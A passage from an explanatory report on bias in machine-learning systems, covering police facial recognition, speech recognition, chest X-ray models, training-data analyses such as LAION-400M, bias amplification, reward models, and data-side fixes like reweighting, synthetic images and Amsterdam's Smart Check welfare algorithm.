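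The new algorithm has been delayed. In December 2025, the Home Office expected police to start using it in 2026. In November 2026, its announcement *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said forces could introduce it from 2027. The announcement also called the algorithm "without bias", which goes further than the laboratory's finding of no gaps on good photographs within a certain range of thresholds.

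The government also plans to require independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and to create a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force that breaks the rules. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed these plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he said it was still unclear whether the watchdog would have enough resources, and who would judge whether a particular use of the technology was effective and acceptable.

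The ICO audited five police forces' use of facial recognition and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces fully or partly accepted, as Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Compliance was worse for searches of stored photographs than for live cameras, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The audits covered how forces govern and use the technology, so they didn't measure how often real searches produce false matches.

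### Speech recognition

Testers usually measure a speech recogniser by its word error rate:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{substituted words} + \text{missing words} + \text{added words}}{\text{words actually spoken}}.$$

If someone says ten words and the software gets one wrong and leaves out another, the rate is 20%.

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with Black and White Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. The gap was about as large for identical phrases spoken by both groups, so differences in grammar or vocabulary could not explain it. The researchers concluded that the systems had trouble with Black speakers' pronunciation and rhythm. They suspected that the training data contained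 too little Black speech, but the companies kept that data secret.

Those five systems are now old. More is known about OpenAI's Whisper, which anyone can download. OpenAI said it trained the first version, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the web, but gave no breakdown of the speakers by race, accent or disability. ElGhazaly and colleagues' test of a small version, described earlier, used audiobooks. These are much clearer than most conversation, so the test is weak evidence of how well Whisper transcribes dialects or impaired speech.

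OpenAI trained a later Whisper model, large-v3, on 1 million hours of audio with transcripts from the web and 4 million hours transcribed by an earlier Whisper model. As with other synthetic labels, if the earlier model mistranscribed an accent, the new one could learn those mistakes as correct answers. It is unclear whether this has widened any gap, because the new model also learned from far more speech.

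An average error rate can also hide the most harmful mistakes. *Careless Whisper* (2024), another study by Koenecke and colleagues, found that Whisper invented whole phrases in about 1% of recordings. It did so more often for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Speakers with aphasia tend to pause longer, and Whisper was more likely to invent words in recordings with long silences. A few invented words barely change the word error rate, but they could matter a great deal in a medical record.

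### Chest X-rays

Medical imaging is easier to study because many models are trained on public datasets. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) trained chest X-ray models on three of these, all from American hospitals, and measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients a model labels as healthy. If a hospital used such a model to decide whose scan to read first, these patients might wait longer for treatment.

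Underdiagnosis was generally more common among women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. It was often even more common among people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, so the labels contained both the radiologists' mistakes and the software's.

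Newer models that learn without a separate list of diagnoses can have the same problem. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero, which learned by matching X-rays from a single Boston hospital with radiologists' reports. The model underdiagnosed marginalised groups more than qualified radiologists did, and Black women were among those it served worst.

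However, a model may underdiagnose one group more often without being worse at recognising disease in that group. In a reply to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that errors in the test labels, differences in how common diseases are, and the use of one cutoff for everyone could produce similar results. Lotfinia and colleagues' audit of X-ray models, described earlier, supports the point about cutoffs.

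### Why an audit rarely finds the cause

The police results show how hard it is to separate these explanations. The Cognitec software found 99.2% of the Asian people at a threshold of 0.85, with a false positive rate of 0.2%, and 98.7% of the White people at a threshold of 0.8, with a false positive rate of 0.04%. These results are fairly similar, so much of the gap between the two groups at 0.8 comes from using the same threshold for both.

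That doesn't work as well for Black people. At 0.85, the software found 96.8% of them and had a false positive rate of 0.6%, both worse than the results for White people at 0.8. Lowering the threshold would find more Black people but also produce more false matches. The software seems to be worse at telling Black faces apart, and no choice of threshold would fix that.

Poor pictures can also cause a gap. NIST found that false negatives, where an algorithm fails to match two pictures of the same person, were more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean when the pictures were low-quality ones from border crossings. With good photographs, these errors were so rare that any difference was hard to measure. Futurescot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland* reports that Scottish inspectors found a software fault had made Police Scotland's custody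 photographs too small, and further compression had left them unsuitable for face searches. If stored photographs are worse in some areas than others, people in those areas may get worse results even from a perfectly balanced model.

Testing several products on the same photographs helps narrow down the cause. Idemia's algorithm had no significant ethnic gap in false matches on the photographs used to test Cognitec's software, so the photographs alone can't explain Cognitec's poor results. But the two algorithms may differ in training data, design and age. Police were using version 5.5 of the Cognitec software when version 5.9 was available, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that its upgrades had greatly reduced bias. An outsider can't tell whether any improvement came from better data or a better design. Finding out would require retraining the same model on different data while keeping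 everything else the same.

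## How much of a model's bias comes from its data?

Outsiders can't retrain Cognitec's software on different faces, but researchers can compare some other models with their public training data. These comparisons bear on an old argument about whether a model's bias comes mostly from biased data or also from developers' choices in training.

### The argument over PULSE

In June 2020, researchers at Duke University released PULSE, a system that turns a pixelated photograph of a face into a sharp one. Many different faces look the same once pixelated, so PULSE has to pick one. When someone gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a White man.

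Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." The network behind PULSE had been trained on mostly White faces, and LeCun said the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades* and co-led Google's ethical AI team at the time, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias," according to The Gradient. In a tutorial that VentureBeat quoted during the dispute, she had said that fairness is about society as well as datasets and maths.

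LeCun answered that he had never meant data was the only cause. He listed four others: the features, the model's architecture, its training objective, and the way people deploy it. But he thought data had become the main cause. Designers of older systems chose the features by hand and could introduce bias that way, while modern networks learn features from raw data.

Another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, objected that the choice of loss matters too. A simple example supports this. Suppose 80% of the faces that fit a blurry picture have a skin tone of 1, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (light), and the other 20% have a skin tone of 0. A model that must give a single answer will choose 0.8 if it minimises the average squared error, but 1 if it minimises the average absolute error. The data is the same in both cases, but the second loss ignores the darker faces completely. (El Mhamdi suggested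 that absolute error might produce *more* Black faces, so the direction of the effect depends on the details.)

PULSE's creators blamed its bias on imbalanced data. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that when they retrained it on a more varied set of faces, it got people's race right between 79% and 90% of the time. More diverse data therefore did not fully solve the problem.

### Different errors from the same data

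Sara Hooker, a Google researcher, pointed out in *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”* (2021) that developers can fix a dataset only if they know in advance which groups the model will harm, and have labels for those groups and for every proxy. It may be easier to change the model's design. According to a summary by the research group FinRegLab, Hooker's examples of design choices that can affect accuracy for underrepresented groups include the length of training and the use of differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any one record.

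An earlier experiment tested a third choice, pruning, in which developers remove most of a network's parameters so that it can run on a device such as a phone. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men 0.85%. Removing 95% of the parameters lowered overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the false positive rate rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women.

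Those are relative increases, and they look different next to the rates themselves.

| Error | Men, full model | Men, pruned | Women, full model | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled blond | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond but missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |

The 49.5% relative increase amounted to less than half a percentage point, and pruning raised the rate of missed blonds more for women than for men. The experiment shows that a design choice can change each group's error rates even when the data stays the same. But the unpruned model already missed 63% of blond men and 19% of blond women, most likely because the data contained too few blond men.

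The effect also depends on how developers prune. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that networks can lose up to 90% of their parameters without becoming more biased if developers use a different pruning method and some extra training.

Data and design interact here, so it makes little sense to attribute a fixed percentage of the bias to each. Pruning did some of its damage because certain groups were rare in the data, which mattered more in a model with less capacity to learn about them.

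### The people in LAION-400M

To compare a model's bias with its data, researchers need to know who is in the data. LAION-400M contains about 400 million captioned pictures from Common Crawl. Earlier studies had labelled the people in only parts of it, but Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled almost all of it in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*.

They used software to draw a box around every person it could find, which gave 277 million boxes. They then discarded boxes less than 30 pixels high or wide, because gender was too hard to judge in them. This left 199,931,986 boxes in 107.5 million pictures. To label the boxes, the researchers had three AI models judge the perceived gender and race of people in a sample, kept the cases where the models agreed, and trained classifiers on those. (For the rare pictures with both men and women in one box, agreement between two models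 was sometimes enough.)

Two people checked the classifier's labels on 648 pictures. It never labeled a man as a woman or a woman as a man, although it sometimes inferred gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden. The race labels were much less certain. They matched the checkers' judgments only moderately well, but the checkers agreed with each other hardly any better.

About 42% of the boxes showed men, 35% showed women, and the rest were unclear or mixed. More than half had no clear race label. White people accounted for 28% of all boxes, about four times the share of Black people, the next largest group.

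The researchers next looked for captions containing any of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in those pictures with the people in the whole dataset. Men appeared 57% more often than expected. The differences by perceived race were larger.

| Perceived race or ethnicity | Appearances with crime words, compared with expected |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
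| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

An increase of 206% means about three times as many appearances as expected. The person pictured with a crime word in the caption may be a victim or a lawyer, but a model trained on these images and captions still learns to connect the word with that kind of face. Captions of Middle Eastern people were also the most negative, with 40% negative when neutral captions are excluded. By the same measure, 33% of captions of men and 21% of captions of women were negative.

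### How well the data predicts the model

Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether the gender balance in LAION-400M predicts the gender bias of models. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they took the pictures that had the word in their caption and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. They compared this share with the gender bias of two kinds of model.

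The first was CLIP, in versions trained on LAION-400M itself. The measure, similar to the word embedding test described earlier, was how much closer a category's list of numbers is to those of women's pictures than to those of men's. The second was the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the measure was the share of women in the 100 pictures it made of a person in each category.

They drew the straight line that best predicted a model's bias from the dataset, and calculated

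$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c (y_c - \hat{y}_c)^2}{\sum_c (y_c - \bar{y})^2}.$$

Here $y_c$ is the model's bias for category $c$, $\hat{y}_c$ is the line's prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the model's average bias across all categories. $R^2$ is 1 if the line predicts every category perfectly and 0 if it does no better than predicting the average for every category.

For CLIP, $R^2$ was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which pictures of men and women the researchers used. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as co-occurrence in the data predicting 60% to 70% of gender bias in these models. More exactly, it predicts that share of the differences between categories, such as "sailor" being more strongly associated with men than "homeowner" is.

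It doesn't tell us how biased a model is on average. Imagine four occupations and three models.

| Women in training pictures | Women in model A's pictures | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 35% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | 95% |

All three models have an $R^2$ of exactly 1. But model B shows women 20 percentage points less often than the data does, and model C exaggerates every imbalance. Training can therefore add a lot of bias even when $R^2$ is high, as long as the added bias follows a regular pattern.

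$R^2$ also does not prove that the data caused the bias. A causal link is very plausible for CLIP, because these versions learned from the same pictures that the researchers counted. Stable Diffusion learned from parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B, so LAION-400M is only a stand-in for its real training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, also point out that Stable Diffusion processes prompts with a component taken from a version of CLIP whose training data is not public. Some of the bias may come from that component. A proper test would require retraining the same model on a rebalanced dataset.

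The remaining 30% to 40% of the variance doesn't measure the algorithm's contribution either, because some of it is probably measurement error and some may come from indirect associations in the data. For example, a word might rarely appear with mentions of women but often appear with a second word that frequently does. Fitting curves instead of a straight line raised $R^2$ by only one to three points.

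The researchers tried the same analysis for race, but the results were inconclusive because too few categories appeared often enough with people who weren't White. This representation bias made the dataset's effect on racial bias harder to measure.

### When a model exaggerates its data

Bias amplification can happen even though training rewards a model for matching its data. Suppose 80% of group A's records have the label "yes", compared with 20% of group B's, and the model can recognise the groups but has no other useful information. Its most accurate yes-or-no predictions are "yes" for everyone in A and "no" for everyone in B. The gap between the groups grows from 60 percentage points in the data to 100 in the predictions.

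Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, studied when this happens. They used standard collections of small pictures of clothes, animals and other things, and divided the kinds of object at random into two classes. They also turned some pictures into negatives, so that being a negative played the part of belonging to a group. This let them choose how strongly group and class went together. For each group and class, they measured

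$$\text{amplification} = \pm\left(\text{predicted share} - \text{labelled share}\right),$$

with the sign chosen so that a positive number means a stronger association than in the data, and took the average. In the example with groups A and B, it would be 20 percentage points.

The models amplified bias mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. Negatives are very easy to spot, so early in training the models relied on them heavily and amplified the bias most. As they learned more about the objects, the amplification declined, though it rose slightly again near the end of training. When the researchers instead had the models identify negatives, with the objects as the groups, the models weakened the bias early in training.

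Amplification also depended on model size, with very small and very large models amplifying bias more than those in between. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. The training setting that gave the best accuracy was not the one that gave the least amplification, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may end up with more bias than necessary.

The groups were artificial and the tasks were simple two-class ones, but the condition probably holds in many real tasks too. For example, a person's gender is often easier to tell from a photograph or résumé than their ability.

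Amplification can also be partly an illusion. Seshadri and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with the training pictures whose captions named the same occupation. They used

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|,$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ is the percentage in the training pictures. For engineers, 25% of the training pictures showed women but only 10% of the generated ones did, so $A$ is $40 - 25 = 15$ points.

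But people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions mentioned the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. The researchers' prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never mentioned gender. Among training pictures of engineers whose captions also left it out, 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated pictures. The amplification shrank as the captions matched the prompts more closely.

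| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 points |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 points |

The last figure is a little low because many of those captions specified a gender. For captions that didn't, amplification was 2.05 points. In the row above that figure, two of the four prompts still showed statistically significant amplification that the researchers couldn't explain. Small changes in wording also had large effects. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

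So Stable Diffusion mostly reproduced an association already in its data, but simply counting the women in the pictures would not reveal it. This doesn't help someone who asks for an engineer and gets a man nine times out of ten, but it does mean that a developer can't set the share of women in a model's output just by setting the same share in its training data. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) call it an open problem to work out what the training data should contain to reach a given target.

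### Stereotypes during training

Language models pick up stereotypes early. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. Most came from two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia. The main tests were CrowS-Pairs, described earlier, and the similar StereoSet. One pair of sentences, for example, calls Italians either lazy or diligent. A score of 50% means no overall preference for the stereotypes.

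In the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has a billion parameters, the score rose most sharply in the first 6.82% of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. This rise happened while the model was acquiring basic language skills. The score then stayed fairly level through the rest of training.

To see whether the text was responsible, the researchers measured how often the words in each stereotype appear together in the training data, using pointwise mutual information:

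$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}.$$

If one word appears in 1% of passages and another in 10%, chance alone would put both in 0.1% of them. If they appear together in 0.3%, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of 3. Models tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when its words appeared together more often in their own training text. This correlation was absent before training and appeared within the first 2,000 steps, which is consistent with models learning stereotypes the same way they learn other word associations. It is still only a correlation, and the researchers estimated the word counts from samples of the text.

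They also compared 25 models that differed only in their training data. Some used different collections of text, some left out a source such as Reddit, and some applied a quality filter. The models' bias profiles were broadly similar, and the differences were hard to predict. Removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. One quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points with one collection and lowered it by 1.85 with another.

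Chance may account for some of this. Yahia and colleagues also compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The models' CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 3.94 points overall, and by 19.44 points for stereotypes about physical appearance. Many of the recipes' effects were no bigger than that, though the comparison is rough because these models were smaller than those in the recipe experiment.

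The similarity between recipes doesn't mean that data is unimportant, because they all drew heavily on English web pages and may have contained much the same stereotypes. But the similarity does weaken the researchers' conclusion that developers should tackle bias in pretraining instead of relying on post-training. They showed that post-training changed these scores little, but most of their changes to the pretraining data also had little effect.

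### From stereotype tests to chatbots

These tests measure which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability. Chatbot users see the model's answers, and the test results may not predict bias in those answers. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) cites a 2021 study of word embeddings that reached the conclusion in its title, *Intrinsic bias metrics do not correlate with application bias*. The same doubt applies to newer models.

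Yahia and colleagues also tested models on question answering, but the early checkpoints often couldn't give a valid answer. None of their models had more than 13 billion parameters. They also examined the internal activations of three small models before and after post-training. They scrambled the words that named a group, which disrupted the stereotype, and then restored the activations at one point in the model to see how much of the preference for the stereotype came back. Activations from the other version of the same model restored it about as well as the model's own, so post-training seems to have left the underlying associations in place.

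The résumé audits described earlier show why this isn't enough to predict behaviour. Many recent models slightly favour women and Black applicants, probably because of post-training. A model can keep associating men with engineering even after it has learned to score women's applications higher.

Released models also differ in how much gender bias they show. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes a study by Rickman, who had models summarise 617 real care records twice, changing only the words that showed the patient's gender. Google's Gemma described women's problems in softer, more emotional terms than men's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. The comparison can't separate the effects of data from those of design, because the two models differ in both.

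### Reward models inherit values

Post-training itself can bring in bias from pretraining. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to score a chatbot's answers the way human raters would. They usually start with a pretrained language model and train it further on the raters' choices.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about freedom, success and ability, while those built on Gemma gave them to words about love, family and friendship. In one earlier comparison, the top answers were "Freedom" and "Love", although the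 same developer had trained both reward models on the same human preferences.

The same difference appeared in the original language models, before anyone had turned them into reward models. It can therefore affect a chatbot twice. In theory, post-training changes the probability of an answer $y$ to

$$P_{\text{new}}(y) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $r(y)$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ controls how much the reward counts. A preference from pretraining is already in $P_{\text{old}}$, and if the reward model started from a similar language model, the preference is in $r$ as well.

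To check that pretraining was the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. It took roughly 100,000 preferences to overcome most of it. But a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after roughly 100,000 preferences. A pair of reward models from other developers showed a large gap after more than 630,000, possibly because those developers had used a method that preserves more of the original language model.

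The experiment rules out the raters' choices as the source of the difference, but it doesn't show what in pretraining produced it, because Llama and Gemma differ in architecture as well as training text. One-word answers are also very different from ordinary conversation, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" isn't discrimination against anyone. Christian and colleagues didn't test whether reward models inherit stereotypes about groups of people in the same way.

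## Does changing the data remove the bias?

The four main ways to reduce a model's bias by changing its training data are to collect more records from a group, give some records more weight, generate extra examples, or replace the label. Collecting or generating examples can reduce representation bias, and a better label can reduce measurement bias. Reweighting weakens the link between a group and an outcome. That helps if the link came from discrimination in the records, but it can do harm if the link is real and matters for the decision.

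### Collecting more faces

*Gender Shades* led to a rare before-and-after test of commercial products. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same photographs through the three products again in August 2018, 15 months after the first test, when all three companies had released new versions. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. In the second test, all five products did worst on darker-skinned women and best on lighter-skinned men. The table shows the gap in error rates between the worst-served and best-served groups.

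| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 points |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three companies from the first audit. Error rates did not rise for lighter-skinned men, and overall error fell too.

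IBM and Microsoft implied that the improvement came from better data. But neither they nor Megvii published their old and new training sets, and any of them could also have changed the network or the training method. They may also have tuned their products for this test. Nobody had given them the photographs, but *Gender Shades* explained how to assemble the same set. The re-audit therefore shows that companies can shrink such a gap within months, but not how much of the improvement came from new data.

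Measurements of IBM's remaining gap differ. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, counting only predictions its software made with at least 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini found an error rate of 17.0%.

Experiments that change only the data, such as those with chest X-rays and GeoDE's household photographs, are better evidence that collecting more data can help, although each extra record helps less than the last. Collecting data can also harm the people it is meant to serve. IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to be in a face recognition dataset.

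### Reweighting records

Reweighting needs no new records. In the method devised by the computer scientists Kamiran and Calders, each record from group $g$ with label $y$ gets the weight

$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}.$$

The weight for each combination of group and label is how common that combination would be if group and label were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. Combinations that are rarer than expected get a weight above 1, so they count for more in training.

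In the earlier hiring example, managers hired 400 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women. Men make up half of the records, and managers hired 32.5% of all applicants, so hired men would make up 16.25% of the records if managers had hired men and women at the same rate. They make up 20%, which gives them a weight of 16.25/20, or 0.8125.

| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
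| Men, hired | 400 | 0.8125 | 325 |
| Men, rejected | 600 | 1.125 | 675 |
| Women, hired | 250 | 1.3 | 325 |
| Women, rejected | 750 | 0.9 | 675 |

After weighting, men and women have the same hiring rate, but the model may still treat equally qualified people differently. In the example, 500 men and 500 women were qualified, and the managers rejected 100 of those men and 250 of those women. A model that uses gender and qualifications would now give qualified men a score of 74% and qualified women 59%, which narrows the gap from 30 points to 15. A gap remains because the weights don't depend on who was qualified, so the 250 qualified women whom the managers rejected still count almost fully as correct rejections.

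Reweighting can also make a model worse for a group whose labels were correct. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues simulated this 3,000 times, with 10,000 people in each dataset, in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026). In one version, a minority group made up a fifth of the data. A medical condition affected 13.5% of the minority and 10% of the majority, and every label was correct.

For a standard statistical model (logistic regression) that knows each person's group, they show that the weights shift a group's scores by about

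$$\text{log odds of the overall rate} - \text{log odds of the group's own rate}.$$

The overall rate here is 10.7%, close to the majority's, so the majority's scores barely change while the minority's fall by 0.26. A minority patient with a true risk of 55% would score about 48%, just under the researchers' 50% cutoff.

After reweighting, the share of cases the model missed in the minority group rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 people in the group. The gap between the groups narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from the minority's results getting worse. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the size of the gap would think reweighting had worked.

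When the minority had the condition less often than the majority, reweighting cut the model's false negative rate for the minority by 11.2 percentage points. Whether to use it therefore depends on why the recorded rates differ. In Ionescu and colleagues' example of postpartum depression, reweighting will hide cases if a minority group really has more of it, but may correct some of the error if the group only appears to have less because doctors screen its members less often.

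### Generating examples of rare groups

A developer can use an image generator to produce as many pictures of a rare group as needed. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on three kinds of medical image in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*. They trained a generator on real images, including some without a diagnosis, and used it to produce images spread evenly across groups, such as men and women, while keeping each disease as common as before. They then trained a diagnostic model on the real and synthetic images together.

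For chest X-rays, researchers trained a model on 201,055 images from one collection and tested it on 17,723 from another. Adding synthetic images to the training data raised the average AUC by 5.2% and cut the gap between men and women by 44.6%. For skin conditions, they kept at most 100 images of one sex in the training data, which came from Hawaii and California. On Australian patients, adding synthetic images raised the share of high-risk conditions that the model caught by 63.5% and shrank the gap between the sexes by a factor of 7.5. The improvement was smaller, at 27.3%, on patients from the original source.

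The generator in the skin study had also learned from unlabelled pictures from Australia and Colombia, so the result doesn't show what a generator can do with 100 images alone. Some of the benefit probably came from those real pictures. Simpler methods can provide much of the same benefit. On tissue slides from a new hospital, a model trained with synthetic images and random colour changes was 48.5% more accurate than one trained on unaltered real images, but only 3.2% more accurate than one trained on real images with random colour changes.

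In the study's 2023 preprint, Ktena and colleagues reported that dermatologists considered only half of a sample of the synthetic skin pictures good enough to diagnose from. When the dermatologists made a diagnosis, they were right about as often as with real pictures.

### Copies or new information?

A generator trained on only a few members of a group can't add facts about the group that were missing from those examples. Suppose a developer has blood pressure readings from 50 patients in a small group, with a standard deviation of 15. The standard error of their average is $15/\sqrt{50}$, or about 2.1. A generator fitted to those readings can produce 5,000 more, but their average will be close to that of the original 50, including any error in it. With 5,000 real patients, the standard error would be about 0.2.

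If the generator has memorised its few examples, adding its output is much like copying those examples, which gives them more weight but adds no information. Ktena and colleagues list memorisation of rare groups and conditions among the unsolved problems.

Synthetic examples can be more useful than copies when the generator combines what it learned from different groups. It might learn what fluid around the lungs looks like from thousands of White patients, then produce images of that condition for a group with very few real images. This works if the condition looks much the same in both groups. Otherwise, the diagnostic model will learn the wrong signs from the synthetic images.

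A larger X-ray study shows both the difficulty and the potential benefit. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) built a generator to produce X-rays for patients of a given sex, age and race. They made equal numbers of requests for four racial groups, used other software to check whether each image matched the requested race, and discarded requests that kept failing. About 37% of requests failed for Asian patients, the group with the fewest real images, compared with less than 0.2% for each of the other groups. The process turned 2,452 real images of Asian patients into 97,903 synthetic ones, and 45,102 of White patients into 155,728.

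Mixing the synthetic images with the real ones did not improve the diagnostic model on patients from the original hospital data. Its AUC was 0.770, compared with 0.772 when it was trained on real images alone. Training on synthetic images first and real images afterwards raised the AUC to 0.798. Across the test datasets, this order also reduced the gap in underdiagnosis between groups by 19.3%.

The gap in AUC between the best-served and worst-served groups changed less consistently. Moroianu and colleagues found that for groups defined by sex and race, it stayed at 0.149 on the original hospital data and fell from 0.051 to 0.038 on another dataset. For sex and age, it fell on three datasets but rose from 0.295 to 0.315 on a fourth, though the rise could be due to chance. None of the four training methods they compared used an unbalanced synthetic dataset, so the results don't show how much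 of the benefit came from balance and how much from having half a million more images.

*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) also recommends training on synthetic images first. It reports that 100 synthetic scan images could replace one labelled real image from a minority group without loss of accuracy or fairness. The model learned general features from the synthetic images, and training on a small set of real ones then adjusted how it made decisions. The method still needed a few hundred real images from the minority group.

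Filters that remove unrealistic examples can't solve the shortage of information either. *MedEqualizer* (2025) describes a system that generates hospital records for small groups and keeps only those that resemble real ones. This removes obvious errors, but if no one in a group has a certain illness in the real records, the filter may also reject a plausible record of a group member who has it.

*Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that models trained only on synthetic faces tend to be less accurate on real ones. Deepfake detectors can also learn the quirks of a particular generator, so an accuracy gap between groups that narrows on synthetic faces may not narrow on real footage. Developers need real test data from each group to find out, even if they train mostly on synthetic data.

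### Replacing the label

When the label is the source of the bias, the most direct remedy is to use a different one. This removed most of the racial bias in the health software described earlier. But a new label can have its own bias. A count of recorded illnesses, for example, leaves out those that no doctor has diagnosed. Better labels may also be hard to get. An employer can't go back and test everyone its managers turned away years ago. Many developers therefore have to keep the old labels and choose a way to adjust them.

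### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam made such an adjustment to a system for screening welfare applications. Caseworkers send suspicious applications to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped an algorithm called Smart Check could take over the first screening, flagging fewer people and finding more of the applications with errors.

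The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, past benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnic background. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case had been "investigation worthy".

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the code and summary figures that Amsterdam gave journalists. More than half of the training records had the positive label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that staff could interpret the label in different ways.

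The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also biased against applicants without Dutch citizenship by most but not all measures.

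| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

These figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data and 47% of the Dutch ones really were "investigation worthy" by the city's standard. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model generally can't give both groups equal results on every measure. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

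To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training records by nationality. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants labelled "investigation worthy" and more to those who weren't, and did the reverse for Western applicants. On the earlier applications, the retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

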